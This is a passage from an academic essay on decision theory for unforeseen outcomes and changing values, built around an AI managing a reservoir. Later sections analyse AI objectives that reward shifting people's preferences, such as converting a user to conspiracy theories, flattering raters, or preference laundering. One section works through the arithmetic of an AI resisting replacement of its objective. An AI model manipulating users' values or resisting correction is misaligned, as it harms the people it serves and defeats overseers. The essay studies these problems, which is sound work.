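To find out how much the agent values the unknown, we need bets that offer something unknown as a prize. Such a prize can be delivered only in states where something new turns up, so Karni and Vierø allow it only in those states. They prove that preferences among the allowed bets determine both a utility for the unknown and a probability of meeting it. The utility is high if the agent is excited by the unknown and low if the agent fears it. In their example, a sailor can reach India by the familiar route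 around the Cape or try sailing west, and only the western route might lead to something unforeseen.

In the reservoir example, we can replace w with the utility of the unknown. The AI should hold the water unless it expects that utility to be below −5.2, and it can work this out before anyone has thought of wetlands.

The theory allows the AI's confidence that its list is complete to rise, fall or stay the same after it discovers the wetland. Suppose the wetland gets a probability of 0.1. If the probability of further surprises falls from 0.2 to 0.1, rain and ordinary dry weather can stay at 0.24 and 0.56. If the probability of further surprises stays at 0.2, the wetland's 0.1 has to come from rain and ordinary dry weather, which fall to 0.21 and 0.49.

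This model is less flexible about values, because it gives every unknown outcome the same utility. The authority might reasonably expect the unforeseen effects of emptying a reservoir to be worse than those of keeping it a little fuller than usual, but the model can't represent that difference.

### A singer and a coin

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley applies a similar rule to propositions. When an agent becomes aware of new propositions, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones stay the same. He distinguishes refinement, which splits propositions the agent already has, from expansion, which adds a proposition incompatible with all of them. Suppose an agent gives "cold and cloudy" a probability of 0.2 and then starts to distinguish humid days from others. This is refinement, so the agent divides the 0.2 between the humid and non-humid cases. If the agent had only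 considered cloud, rain, snow and sunshine, and now thinks of mist, this is expansion. The old probabilities have to shrink, but if "cold and rainy" was four times as probable as "cold and snowy", it still is.

In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) presents two counterexamples. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both had a probability of 0.5, so if their ratio can't change, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

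We could give up that ratio and keep the one between Bob and the landlord. That seems right here. But in the other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and only the probability of a lion should fall.

| | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
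|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both examples | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| The singer, afterwards | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The coin, afterwards | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both examples have the same probabilities and the same logical relations between the propositions, so no rule that uses only these can give both answers.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, had already proposed a narrower rule because of other counterexamples. It preserves the ratio between two propositions' probabilities only if the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to them, meaning that both are incompatible with the new possibility or that supposing it true leaves their ratio unchanged. The landlord and Bob therefore stay equally probable, and the probability that a tenant is singing can rise. But heads and the lion are also both incompatible with Stonehenge, so they must stay equally probable too.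 Giving Stonehenge any positive probability then pushes heads below 0.5, even though an unfamiliar engraving is no reason to think the coin is biased.

The reservoir calculation had the same fault. The probability of rain fell from 0.3 to 0.24 only because the AI had thought of wetlands. If the wetland's 0.2 comes entirely from the probability of dry weather, rain stays at 0.3, releasing is still worth 3.8, and holding is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.2w = 4 + 0.2w. If the wetland would breed malarial mosquitoes and the authority scores it at −3, holding is worth 3.4, so the AI should release the water. Under reverse Bayesianism, holding is worth 3.88 and releasing 3.44, so the AI would hold the water.

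Mahtani thinks the right answer depends on attitudes the agent already had without being conscious of them. If the singer shouts that he is another tenant, you will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit to what looks like shared housing, but astonished if you have known the household for years. She argues that a difference in your earlier attitudes explains this, even though you had never consciously considered another tenant in either case. This is plausible for tenants and coins, but she sets aside radically new concepts and transformative experiences, which are the cases closest to values nobody has conceived. An AI that works from an explicit table might not have such hidden attitudes about anything missing from the table.

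Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani with a two-stage process in which the agent first revises what it is aware of and then extends its probabilities. On this approach, the AI might first settle whether a wetland is one of the ways a dry year can turn out, then use the answer to determine which ratios to keep. Schipper (2025) shows that even an agent that follows reverse Bayesianism may appear to violate it. If the agent is slightly unsure of its probabilities and keeps other sets of probabilities in reserve, a discovery can change which set it trusts most.

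### The catch-all proposition

The AI could avoid expansion. A Boolean algebra that contains "the level is normal", "there is a drought" and "there is a flood" also contains "none of these is true", which philosophers call a catch-all proposition. Discovering the wetland splits the catch-all into "there is a wetland" and "something else happens". If the AI had already assigned a probability of 0.2 to "the weather is dry and holding leads to something not on the list", the discovery wouldn't have to affect the probability of rain.

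The usual objection to a catch-all is that nobody has a principled way to give it a probability. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability". De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that we often have evidence about possibilities we can't describe. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories gets a wrapped book from a friend and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. If the friend loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the best guess. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories later failed has a reason to expect a theory that nobody has formulated yet. Possibilities we can name may be harder to judge. Someone with no training in physics can name two rival theories with no idea which is likelier.

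Karni and Vierø mention one formula for the probability of the catch-all, which goes back to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. After N observations of t different kinds, the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is 1/(N + t + 1). If the authority has recorded 96 nights and three kinds of outcome, that probability is 1/100. The rule is crude because it ignores everything except the counts, but it shows that the number need not be arbitrary.

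De Canson concludes that an orthodox Bayesian should treat all awareness growth as refinement. Her argument suits the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, which already uses a Boolean algebra. But the argument concerns belief, and an objective also needs a desirability for the catch-all. An authority with long records could estimate that desirability by averaging the scores it gave past surprises once it understood them. The average would be a reasonable guide to similar surprises, but not to a wetland unlike anything in the records.

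### Refining an act

An agent that expects its awareness to grow must also decide whether to act now or think further. In a talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson argued that rationality puts few general constraints on how we respond to a discovery, but surprisingly strict constraints on how we expect to respond to discoveries we anticipate. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, use a constraint of this kind to show when an agent should refine its values before acting on them.

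In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange. Each thinks that sharing it would be no better than fighting over it. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. Their original option, "share the orange", had grouped a division that suits both of them with one that suits neither.

Formally, the agent works with a small algebra of propositions inside a larger one. To refine an act A, it finds two propositions it had not considered, B₁ and B₂, exactly one of which is true whenever A is true. It then replaces A in its list of options with "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". Repeating this can produce any finite number of variants. The agent can also include a catch-all act, "do something I haven't thought of", and discover new options by refining it.

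Before it refines A, the agent doesn't know what B₁ and B₂ will be. London and Mohseni give it a probability distribution over four numbers instead, the desirabilities u₁ and u₂ that it will assign to the variants and the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that it will give them. Their refinement reflection principle requires

U₀(A) = E[(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂)/(p₁ + p₂)],

where U₀(A) is the act's present desirability and E is an expected value. The fraction is Jeffrey's formula applied to the two variants. The agent can expect to change its mind about A, but not in any particular direction. If the AI thought that closer study would on balance make holding look worse, it should already value holding less.

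They also require refinement uncertainty, meaning that the agent is unsure what it will find. Under their definition, the agent must give every region of possible findings some probability, but the proof needs only some chance that u₁ and u₂ differ and a nonzero probability for each variant.

Their Theorem 4 says that, under these conditions, refining an act that is currently the best option always has positive expected value if it costs nothing. The proof is short:

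1. The larger of two numbers is at least as great as any weighted average of them, and strictly greater if they differ and both have positive weight.
2. Since there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ differ, the expected value of the larger one exceeds the expected value of their average.
3. By the reflection principle, the expected value of their average is the act's present desirability.
4. After refining, the agent can choose the better variant, so it expects to do better than it would with the original act.

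In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information about facts never lowers expected utility. London and Mohseni's theorem extends the idea to learning what one's options are worth.

### What a closer look is worth

Holding the water is worth 5.6 in the original problem. Suppose the AI could hold it in either of two basins, but has never distinguished them. If it held the water without looking closer, it would be equally likely to use either. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a closer look would show one basin to be worth 8.6 and the other 2.6, and a 50% chance that it would show both to be worth 5.6.

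| Finding | Chance | Average of the two basins | Better basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basins differ | 0.5 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| The basins are equally good | 0.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Expected value | | 5.6 | 7.1 |

Refining the act raises the AI's expected value from 5.6 to 7.1, a gain of 1.5. If taking the closer look reduces value by 1, the net expected gain is 0.5. Half the time the look brings no benefit and the AI ends up with 4.6, and half the time it ends up with 7.6.

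The AI gains from distinguishing variants of an act only if it can choose between them. "Hold and it rains" is worth 0 and "hold and it stays dry" is worth 8, but the AI can't secure the 8 because it can't choose the weather. Variants are also more specific than the original act, so they can't be more probable than it, and we have to compare acts by desirability alone. One passage in the paper instead multiplies each act's desirability by its probability. If the AI had given holding a probability of 0.5, that would score holding at 0.5 × 5.6 = 2.8 and the better basin at 0.25 × 8.6 = 2.15, so a good discovery would look like a loss. The theorem and its proof correctly use desirability.

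London and Mohseni give a rule for when to stop refining if every refinement has the same cost. They assume that each refinement has a smaller expected gain than the one before and that the gains shrink towards zero. The agent should then keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the cost. For example, if the expected gains are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.7 and the cost is 1, the agent should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and then act.

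The assumption that gains shrink can fail. Distinguishing the basins might gain only 0.4 by itself but make it possible to ask which basin suits which season, a second refinement that gains 3. Together the two refinements would have a net gain of 1.4, but an agent that looked only one step ahead would never make the first.

London and Mohseni also apply refinement to conflicts. An authority that can't compare a flooded cemetery with a lost harvest may find a way to hold the water that is better for both the graves and the crops than releasing it. It can then choose that option without comparing the two values. The theorem assumes some chance that such an option exists, so it gives a reason to look for one but doesn't guarantee finding it.

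In their bargaining theorem, two parties divide something and then discover that it has two parts, which they may value differently. Both do better on average by refining, and they gain most when each wants what the other doesn't, like the arborist and the baker. The proof assumes that making more agreements possible never leaves either party worse off under the Nash bargaining solution. That isn't true in general, so the proof needs repair, although the orange example doesn't depend on it.

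### What the agent must already have

An agent that uses Theorem 4 needs probabilities for findings that it can't describe. London and Mohseni's device lets the AI expect that "some variant will be worth 8.6" without knowing what the variant is. Those probabilities determine whether it should think further. If the chance that the basins differ is 1/4 instead of 1/2, the expected gain is 0.75, which is less than the 1 unit of value that thinking uses up. London and Mohseni point out that people expect more from reflecting on new problems than on familiar ones. An AI could set its probabilities using records of how often a closer look had helped, much as de Canson would use the history of physics to judge a catch-all.

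The reflection principle also permits an error that would erase the gain. Suppose both basins are really worth 5.6, but the AI's closer look overrates one by 3 and underrates the other by 3, with each basin equally likely to be the overrated one. The findings match those in the table, and each basin's possible ratings average 5.6, so the principle holds. The AI picks the basin it rates at 8.6, gets 5.6, and has also spent resources on the study. The theorem establishes only that the agent expects to find an option it will rate more highly. For that option to actually be better, the AI's ratings of the separate variants must also be accurate on average.

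The size of the gain depends on which probability and utility represent the agent, since Jeffrey-Bolker preferences don't usually fix a unique pair. Suppose the AI is equally likely to release and to hold, and we apply the transformation with c = 0.1 to its desirabilities after subtracting 4.7. If the chances of the two findings stay the same, the gain falls from 1.5 to 0.99. Engineers would therefore have to settle on one representation before subtracting a cost from the gain. A note by London and Mohseni lists extra assumptions that would make the pair unique, such as unbounded utilities or comparisons of probability, but it doesn't describe the range of alternatives without those assumptions, as Bolker's theorem does.

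London and Mohseni expect similar results in Savage's framework but have not proved them. The results don't carry over automatically, because an act in Savage's theory already gives one outcome for every state. If the two basins lead to different outcomes, they are two different acts, and "hold the water" doesn't identify either of them. A Savage version would probably have to enlarge the sets of acts and states, as Karni and Vierø do.

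The most important assumption is the larger algebra, which contains every conceivable proposition, including those the agent hasn't thought of. London and Mohseni compare the agent with an unbounded one that has already settled the value of every possible act. The theorist can therefore represent an unconceived value even though the agent can't. This works well for the orange, because the arborist wanted the seeds before thinking about how to divide the fruit. London and Mohseni say their results concern commitments an agent already endorses and can specify more precisely, and they distinguish these from experiences that change what someone cares about. If residents would come to love the wetland only after living beside it for years, the authority can't discover that value by examining its present commitments more closely.

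## How should an objective count values that will change or be created?

Suppose the authority knows the outcome of each of its options. If the AI lets enough water through the dam, the river below keeps flowing. If it holds the water back, the riverbed dries out and the reservoir grows into a large lake. Residents today much prefer the river. But in other valleys the authority has watched, people who had lived beside a lake for twenty years no longer minded the dry riverbed and would not have wanted the river back.

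| | Residents' score today | Their score after twenty years beside the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Flowing river | 8 | 4 |
| Dry riverbed and lake | 2 | 9 |

If the river keeps flowing, residents' tastes stay as they are. The authority has thought of every outcome, but it still has to decide how much the right-hand column should count.

### Future tastes as states or as outcomes

In Savage's theory, we can include residents' future tastes in the states. In one state, residents would get used to a dry riverbed, and in the other they never would. The states describe how residents would respond because whether they actually get used to it depends on what the AI does. A dry riverbed is then worth more in one state than in the other, so the utility is state-dependent, and we can no longer infer from the AI's choices how likely it thinks each state is.

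Or we can include people's tastes in the outcomes, such as "a dry riverbed that people no longer mind" and "a dry riverbed that people still mind". Each outcome then has a single score. But the rectangular field assumption requires the AI to rank an act that leads to "a dry riverbed that people no longer mind" among people who would never stop minding it.

| | Residents would get used to it (0.9) | They never would (0.1) | Expected utility |
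|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the river | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Dry the riverbed | v | 2 | 0.9v + 0.2 |

The AI should dry the riverbed if v is above about 8.67. v is 9 if the authority uses the residents' later score and 2 if it uses today's score, so the AI should dry the riverbed only if the authority uses the later one. Both versions of the table need a number for v, and Savage's theory doesn't supply one.

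### Choosing between menus

The authority could also postpone the decision. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, or sets of options from which the agent will later pick one. Suppose the authority is designing a new dam. A dam with a fixed outlet would always keep the river flowing, one with no outlet would always create a lake, and one with a gate would let people choose in twenty years.

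An authority that already knew it would prefer the river would consider the gate just as good as the fixed outlet. If it strictly prefers the gate to both other designs, it must be unsure which tastes it will have. Suppose it considers today's tastes and the lake-lovers' tastes equally likely. The fixed outlet is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, and the dam with no outlet is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The gate is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, because people will use it to get the river or the lake, whichever they then prefer.

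Kreps's theorem starts from a ranking of menus and derives the tastes. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and a larger menu must be at least as good as any menu it contains. Also, if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them must still bring none after the menu has grown in other ways. If there are finitely many options, a ranking that meets these conditions fits the formula

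V(x) = Σ max U(b, s),

where the maximum is over the options b in the menu x and the sum is over a set of possible future tastes s. The agent behaves as if it had a list of tastes it might come to have, even though the axioms never mention tastes.

But the list may not be the right one. Someone who studied the authority's choices between dams could give today's tastes a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2 and halve the utilities that go with them. Every menu's value would then fall by a third, and the ranking would stay the same. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out more generally that the standard versions of the theory can't separate an agent's possible tastes from its beliefs about how likely they are.

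With three options, even the tastes are uncertain. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider an agent that simply prefers longer menus. In their example, adapted to the valley, two sets of three possible tastes explain this ranking equally well.

| | Utilities under tastes 1, 2 and 3 | Utilities under tastes 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
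| River | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Lake | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Meadow | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

With either set, every menu of two options is worth 5, the full menu is worth 6, and every single option is worth less than 5. Yet the sets have no taste in common, because each of tastes 1 to 3 ranks two options equally and none of tastes 4 to 6 does.

Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus contain lotteries. One such menu offers the river or a coin toss between lake and meadow. Adding a coin toss between river and lake leaves the menu's value at 5 under tastes 1 to 3, but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under tastes 4 to 6, because someone with taste 5 would choose the new lottery. Dekel and colleagues prove that menus of lotteries determine an essentially unique set of tastes, provided each taste obeys the expected-utility axioms. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*,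 separate the probabilities from the utilities by adding data on what the agent later picks from its menus. An authority would have to wait twenty years for such data about its residents.

Kreps's formula also assumes that the agent is happy to let its future tastes guide it. An authority that regarded love of the lake as corruption might prefer the fixed outlet, so that nobody could drain the river. Dekel and colleagues allow for this by dropping the condition that larger menus are never worse. A bigger limitation here is that the formula treats the possible tastes as the same whichever menu the agent chooses. In the original valley, though, people come to love the lake only by living beside it. If the river flows for twenty years, nobody will want to use the gate, so building it will have gained nothing.

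### "We will come to value the lake"

In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, "residents stop minding the dry riverbed" is a proposition like any other. Suppose the authority assigns a desirability of 5 to a dry riverbed that nobody minds and 2 to one that people still mind. If people would stop minding with probability 0.9, the AI can value drying the riverbed at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 without ranking any impossible acts.

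The residents' change of taste has a desirability too. If the AI is equally likely to keep the river and to dry it, the authority's prospects are worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4.7 = 6.35. Residents can stop minding a dry riverbed only if there is one, so the news that they will stop minding is worth 5, which makes it bad news because 5 is less than 6.35. But if the authority already knows that the river is lost, the same news raises the value of its prospects from 4.7 to 5. An agent can therefore regard coming to value something as bad news, but as good news if it already knows that the thing will happen.

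This is an advantage, because the agent can have attitudes toward its own future values. But the 5 is still the authority's present evaluation. Jeffrey's formula would work just as well with today's 2 or the later 9, and if the 9 were used, the AI should dry the riverbed. The theory lets us ask how good a dry riverbed would be if nobody minded it, but the authority has to supply the answer.

### Are desires beliefs about the good?

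Perhaps the authority could answer by forming beliefs about what is good. If an AI desired things to the degree that it believed them good, it could treat a change of values as a kind of learning. It would assign a probability to the dry riverbed being good and revise it as evidence came in.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 that this can't work. His paper, *Desire as belief* (reprinted as Lewis 1999), describes a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is affable, fair-minded and an old friend of yours. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe hiring him would be good. Lewis's opponent says that a belief moved you against your desires. Lewis follows David Hume in holding that only desires move us, and replies that you also had a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

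His argument concerns the thesis that a rational agent's desire for a proposition A equals its probability for another proposition, Å, which says that A is good. A short version that he published in 1996 runs as follows, with desirability on a scale from 0 to 1:

1. By the thesis, Des(A) = P(Å), both before and after the agent learns anything.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. (This premise is called Invariance.)
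3. After the agent learns A, its probability for Å is P(Å | A). By steps 1 and 2, this must equal the old P(Å), so A and Å must be independent.
4. But ordinary learning can make independent propositions dependent.

Let A be "the river runs dry". Suppose A and Å are independent and each has probability 1/2, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. A reliable informant then says that at least one of them is true. This rules out the case in which both are false, so P(Å) rises to 2/3. But P(Å | A) is still 1/2. By step 1, the desirability of A is now 2/3, but by step 3 it should be 1/2.

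*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) rejects step 2. Jeffrey gave the tautology a desirability of zero, and as a proposition becomes certain, its desirability approaches the tautology's. This fits the idea of desirability as news value, since hearing that you will survive the day is barely good news if you are already almost sure of it. But it depends on resetting the tautology's desirability to zero each time the agent learns something. We didn't do that in the original reservoir problem, so the desirability of holding the water stayed at 5.6 however confident the AI was that it would hold it. On that convention Invariance is true, so the paper's objection doesn't answer Lewis's argument.

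Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, give one that doesn't depend on the zero. They treat a possible world as a pair, in which one part settles all the physical facts and the other settles what is good. If the agent considers the two parts independent, learning facts never changes its beliefs about value, and the thesis and Invariance are consistent for factual propositions. The informant's message caused trouble because it mixed fact and value. Bradley and List say that where facts and values are correlated, we should expect to evaluate A differently after learning it, so Invariance loses its appeal. The consistent version is of little use to the authority, though, because the authority's best evidence about whether a dry riverbed is good consists of facts about how people live beside one.

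Hájek and Pettit say in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that the argument also assumes Å is the same proposition whoever considers it and whatever they believe. If "good" partly depends on the agent's state of mind, Å can change as the agent learns, and the contradiction disappears. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, because nothing would then make Å the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply can be easy and still succeed. In the valley example, however, defining "good" by the standards of whoever is judging brings back the question of who should judge.

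*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* raises a simpler problem for the thesis with an example in which two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so by the thesis its desirability is close to 1. Saving both should be about twice as desirable, but a probability cannot exceed 1. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* suggests that causal decision theory offers a way around Lewis's argument, but the example is a problem for the causal version of the thesis too.

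The remedy is to let goodness come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational agent desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness:

Des(A) = Σ i · P(Gᵢ | A),

where Gᵢ says that the world is good to degree i. If the authority thinks a dry riverbed has a 60% chance of being good to degree 2 and a 40% chance of being good to degree 9, its desirability is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8. This is Jeffrey's formula with worlds grouped by how good they are, so it is consistent with decision theory. An AI can therefore be uncertain about value and learn about it. But Broome's formula doesn't determine what makes a world good to degree 9. On Hume's view it is ultimately what people desire, and in the valley those desires depend on what the AI does.

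### Whose values count?

The simplest policy is to count only present values. A strong advantage of this policy is that it gives the AI no credit for producing people who are easy to please. The strongest objection is that tastes may change whatever the AI does. Suppose newcomers who love boating are going to fill the valley anyway. In twenty years almost everyone will score the lake at 9 and the river at 4, but the AI will keep the river flowing to satisfy values that hardly anyone still holds. It might even try to keep the boaters out, because they would vote to stop the river. A defender can reply that present residents may want later residents to have what those later residents value. Some do, but the policy gives no weight to what later residents want if present residents don't care about them.

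The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that we can rationally make such choices in the standard way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes her two kinds of transformation. An experience is epistemically transformative if, like tasting Vegemite, we can't know what it is like without having it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes our core preferences. Becoming a parent is her main example of both. You can't assign a value to parenthood beforehand, because you don't know what it will be like for you. As Bykvist puts it, you also may not know whether to consult the career-driven person you are or the family-oriented person you expect to become.

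The strongest objection to the first part is that we can estimate values without knowing exactly what an experience is like. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that we know something about a new experience from its resemblance to familiar ones, often enough to assign probabilities to how desirable we would find it. For example, you can learn something about being a parent by raising a much younger sibling. Paul answers that if you learn enough this way, parenthood is no longer transformative for you. Reports from other people help too, but only if you know that you aren't exceptional. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives an example in which half of all parents might describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural would. The authority has the same problem if its residents consider the river sacred and people in the other valleys didn't.

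These replies don't address the second part. Even when we gave the authority perfect forecasts of the residents' later scores, it didn't know which scores to use.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, uses them all. He wrote the book after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and Pettigrew describes himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. A person should combine their present probabilities with a weighted average of all these selves' utilities. Ignoring past selves, let w be the weight on the residents' future values. Keeping the river is worth 8, because their values won't change. Drying the riverbed is worth

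2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w.

With equal weights that is 5.5, so the river stays. It goes only if w is above 6/7.

The average needs a common scale for utilities at different times. If we doubled the unit of the lake-lovers' utility, their 9 would become 18 and the equal-weight average would be 10, which would favor the lake over the river. Their preferences don't rule out this change of unit. Pettigrew discusses another objection, that the answer can depend on how finely we divide the states. He replies that we should use states that specify everything any of the selves cares about. That would be hard for an authority that can't yet imagine what its residents will care about in twenty years.

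The strongest objection to using the average for an AI is that it rewards changing people. Suppose the AI could make residents adore the lake and score it at 100. Drying the riverbed would then be worth 2 + 98w, which is more than 8 whenever w is above about 0.06. A large enough change of taste therefore overrides weights that would have preserved the river under an ordinary one. The same thing could happen without changing anybody, if the lake attracted new residents who adored it and the average included them.

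Asking people afterwards whether they approve is no safeguard. Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which are small changes in how officials present a choice. One proposed test of a nudge is whether people later approve of it. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

Counting future values may be useful when the values that change are the AI's own. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* applies Pettigrew's average to an AI whose developers may want to replace its objective. An AI that counts only its present objective has a reason to resist, since its successor will pursue something else. An AI that also counts the objective it would have afterwards has less reason to resist, but may still do so. If resisting is worth 8, and accepting is worth 2 by the old objective and 9 by the new one, then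 with equal weights accepting averages 5.5 and the AI still resists. The arithmetic is the same as for the river.

### Rewards that the AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in reinforcement learning. They extend the Markov decision process with a set Θ of cognitive states, each of which covers a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at a given time. The person in cognitive state θ judges each step by a reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities

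T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

give the chance that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal according to every R_θ that the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it stops, he returns to normal. Ordinary Bob scores each showing at −100, and converted Bob scores it at 100. Suppose ordinary Bob scores doing nothing at 0. If the objective adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, showing him the theories for three steps totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which beats the total of 0 for leaving him alone.

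They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment counts.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each step | the AI converts Bob |
| Final reward | the person's at the end, applied to every step | the AI converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start, applied to every step | the AI prevents later changes of mind |
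| Natural shifts reward | the judgment the person would have had without the AI | the AI can't help people improve on this, and may still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each step, but the AI must not alter how their values develop | often the AI can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | the person's now, for the next step only | the AI chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one judgment that the designers consider correct | the designers must choose it, and the AI may still lead people away from it |
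| ParetoUD | every judgment the person could come to have | often the AI can only do nothing |

Initial reward can still lead an AI to change people, even though the AI gains nothing by making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The AI can motivate him to become one, but once he does, he will hate it. By his initial values, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there, where his reward is −10 per step by the values he then has.

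Shortening the AI's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases with one possible, irreversible change of values. They prove that an AI that maximises real-time reward will make the change if doing so raises the long-run average reward and the AI plans far enough ahead. A shorter horizon can remove this incentive, but an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets more clicks now and loses the user's trust later.

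ParetoUD is their own proposal. It allows a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ.

It selects a passing policy such that no other passing policy is better for some versions and worse for none. The AI may change people, but only in ways that every version accepts. Ordinary Bob rejects any conspiracy theories, so the AI does nothing.

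For a dam, it isn't clear what doing nothing means. If the gates are open, inaction keeps the river, and today's residents veto drying it by 8 to 2. If the gates are shut, inaction creates the lake, and the people the residents would become veto opening the gates by 9 to 4. The outcome therefore depends on the gates' current position. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice.

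They conclude that each objective either risks encouraging harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their small invented examples show that each one can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Some systems in current use have similar incentives. Recommender systems trained on clicks roughly maximise real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Language models are usually trained on human comparisons, which is closer to maximising final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, and by then flattery can have won them over.

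In Carroll and colleagues' model, R_θ scores steps in the world but not the change from one θ to another, so Bob can't directly object to becoming a conspiracy theorist. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory could fill this gap, because it gives "I become a conspiracy theorist" its own desirability. An AI could then take account of what Bob thinks about being changed. This wouldn't settle the conflict between his earlier and later views, because converted Bob may be glad that he changed. Bob's scores don't settle it either, since the same scores could describe an education in opera that he first resists and later loves. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that retelling an example without altering its mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

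### Limits on influence

Work from 2026 mostly accepts that AI systems will change what people value, and focuses on how to limit this. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a system that holds people to their past preferences becomes steadily more misaligned as society changes. The paper also cites Kanwal and Tran's argument that alignment is a matter of "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favors systems that learn each user's preferences, but warns that these systems could gradually shift those preferences in commercially or politically useful directions, which it calls preference laundering. Satisfaction surveys wouldn't detect the shift, because users would be getting what they had come to want.

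*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes bounded influence, a limit on how far a person's preferences under the AI can move from what they would be under a baseline policy. The limit caps both the distance at each step and the total distance over the whole period, so the AI can't change people too fast or too much. Where we can't observe preferences directly, we can compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation.

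The baseline can be a human doing the same job instead of inaction. For an educational AI it might be a human tutor, who also changes what students care about. For the reservoir it might be a human operator. The residents' change of taste then counts entirely as influence if the operator would have kept the river, and not at all if the operator would also have let the lake grow. A human baseline is easier to apply than inaction, and it permits some beneficial influence, which the constrained version of real-time reward forbids.

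But the caps measure how far values move, regardless of whether the change is for the better. An AI that slowly made residents indifferent to drowned farmland could stay within the caps, while one that quickly ended a widespread and groundless fear of the dam might exceed them. The main concern in *Constructive Alignment* is large or rapid shifts that leave people worse off. To apply that test to the valley, the authority would have to decide whether people who have come to love the lake are worse off than people who still have their river.
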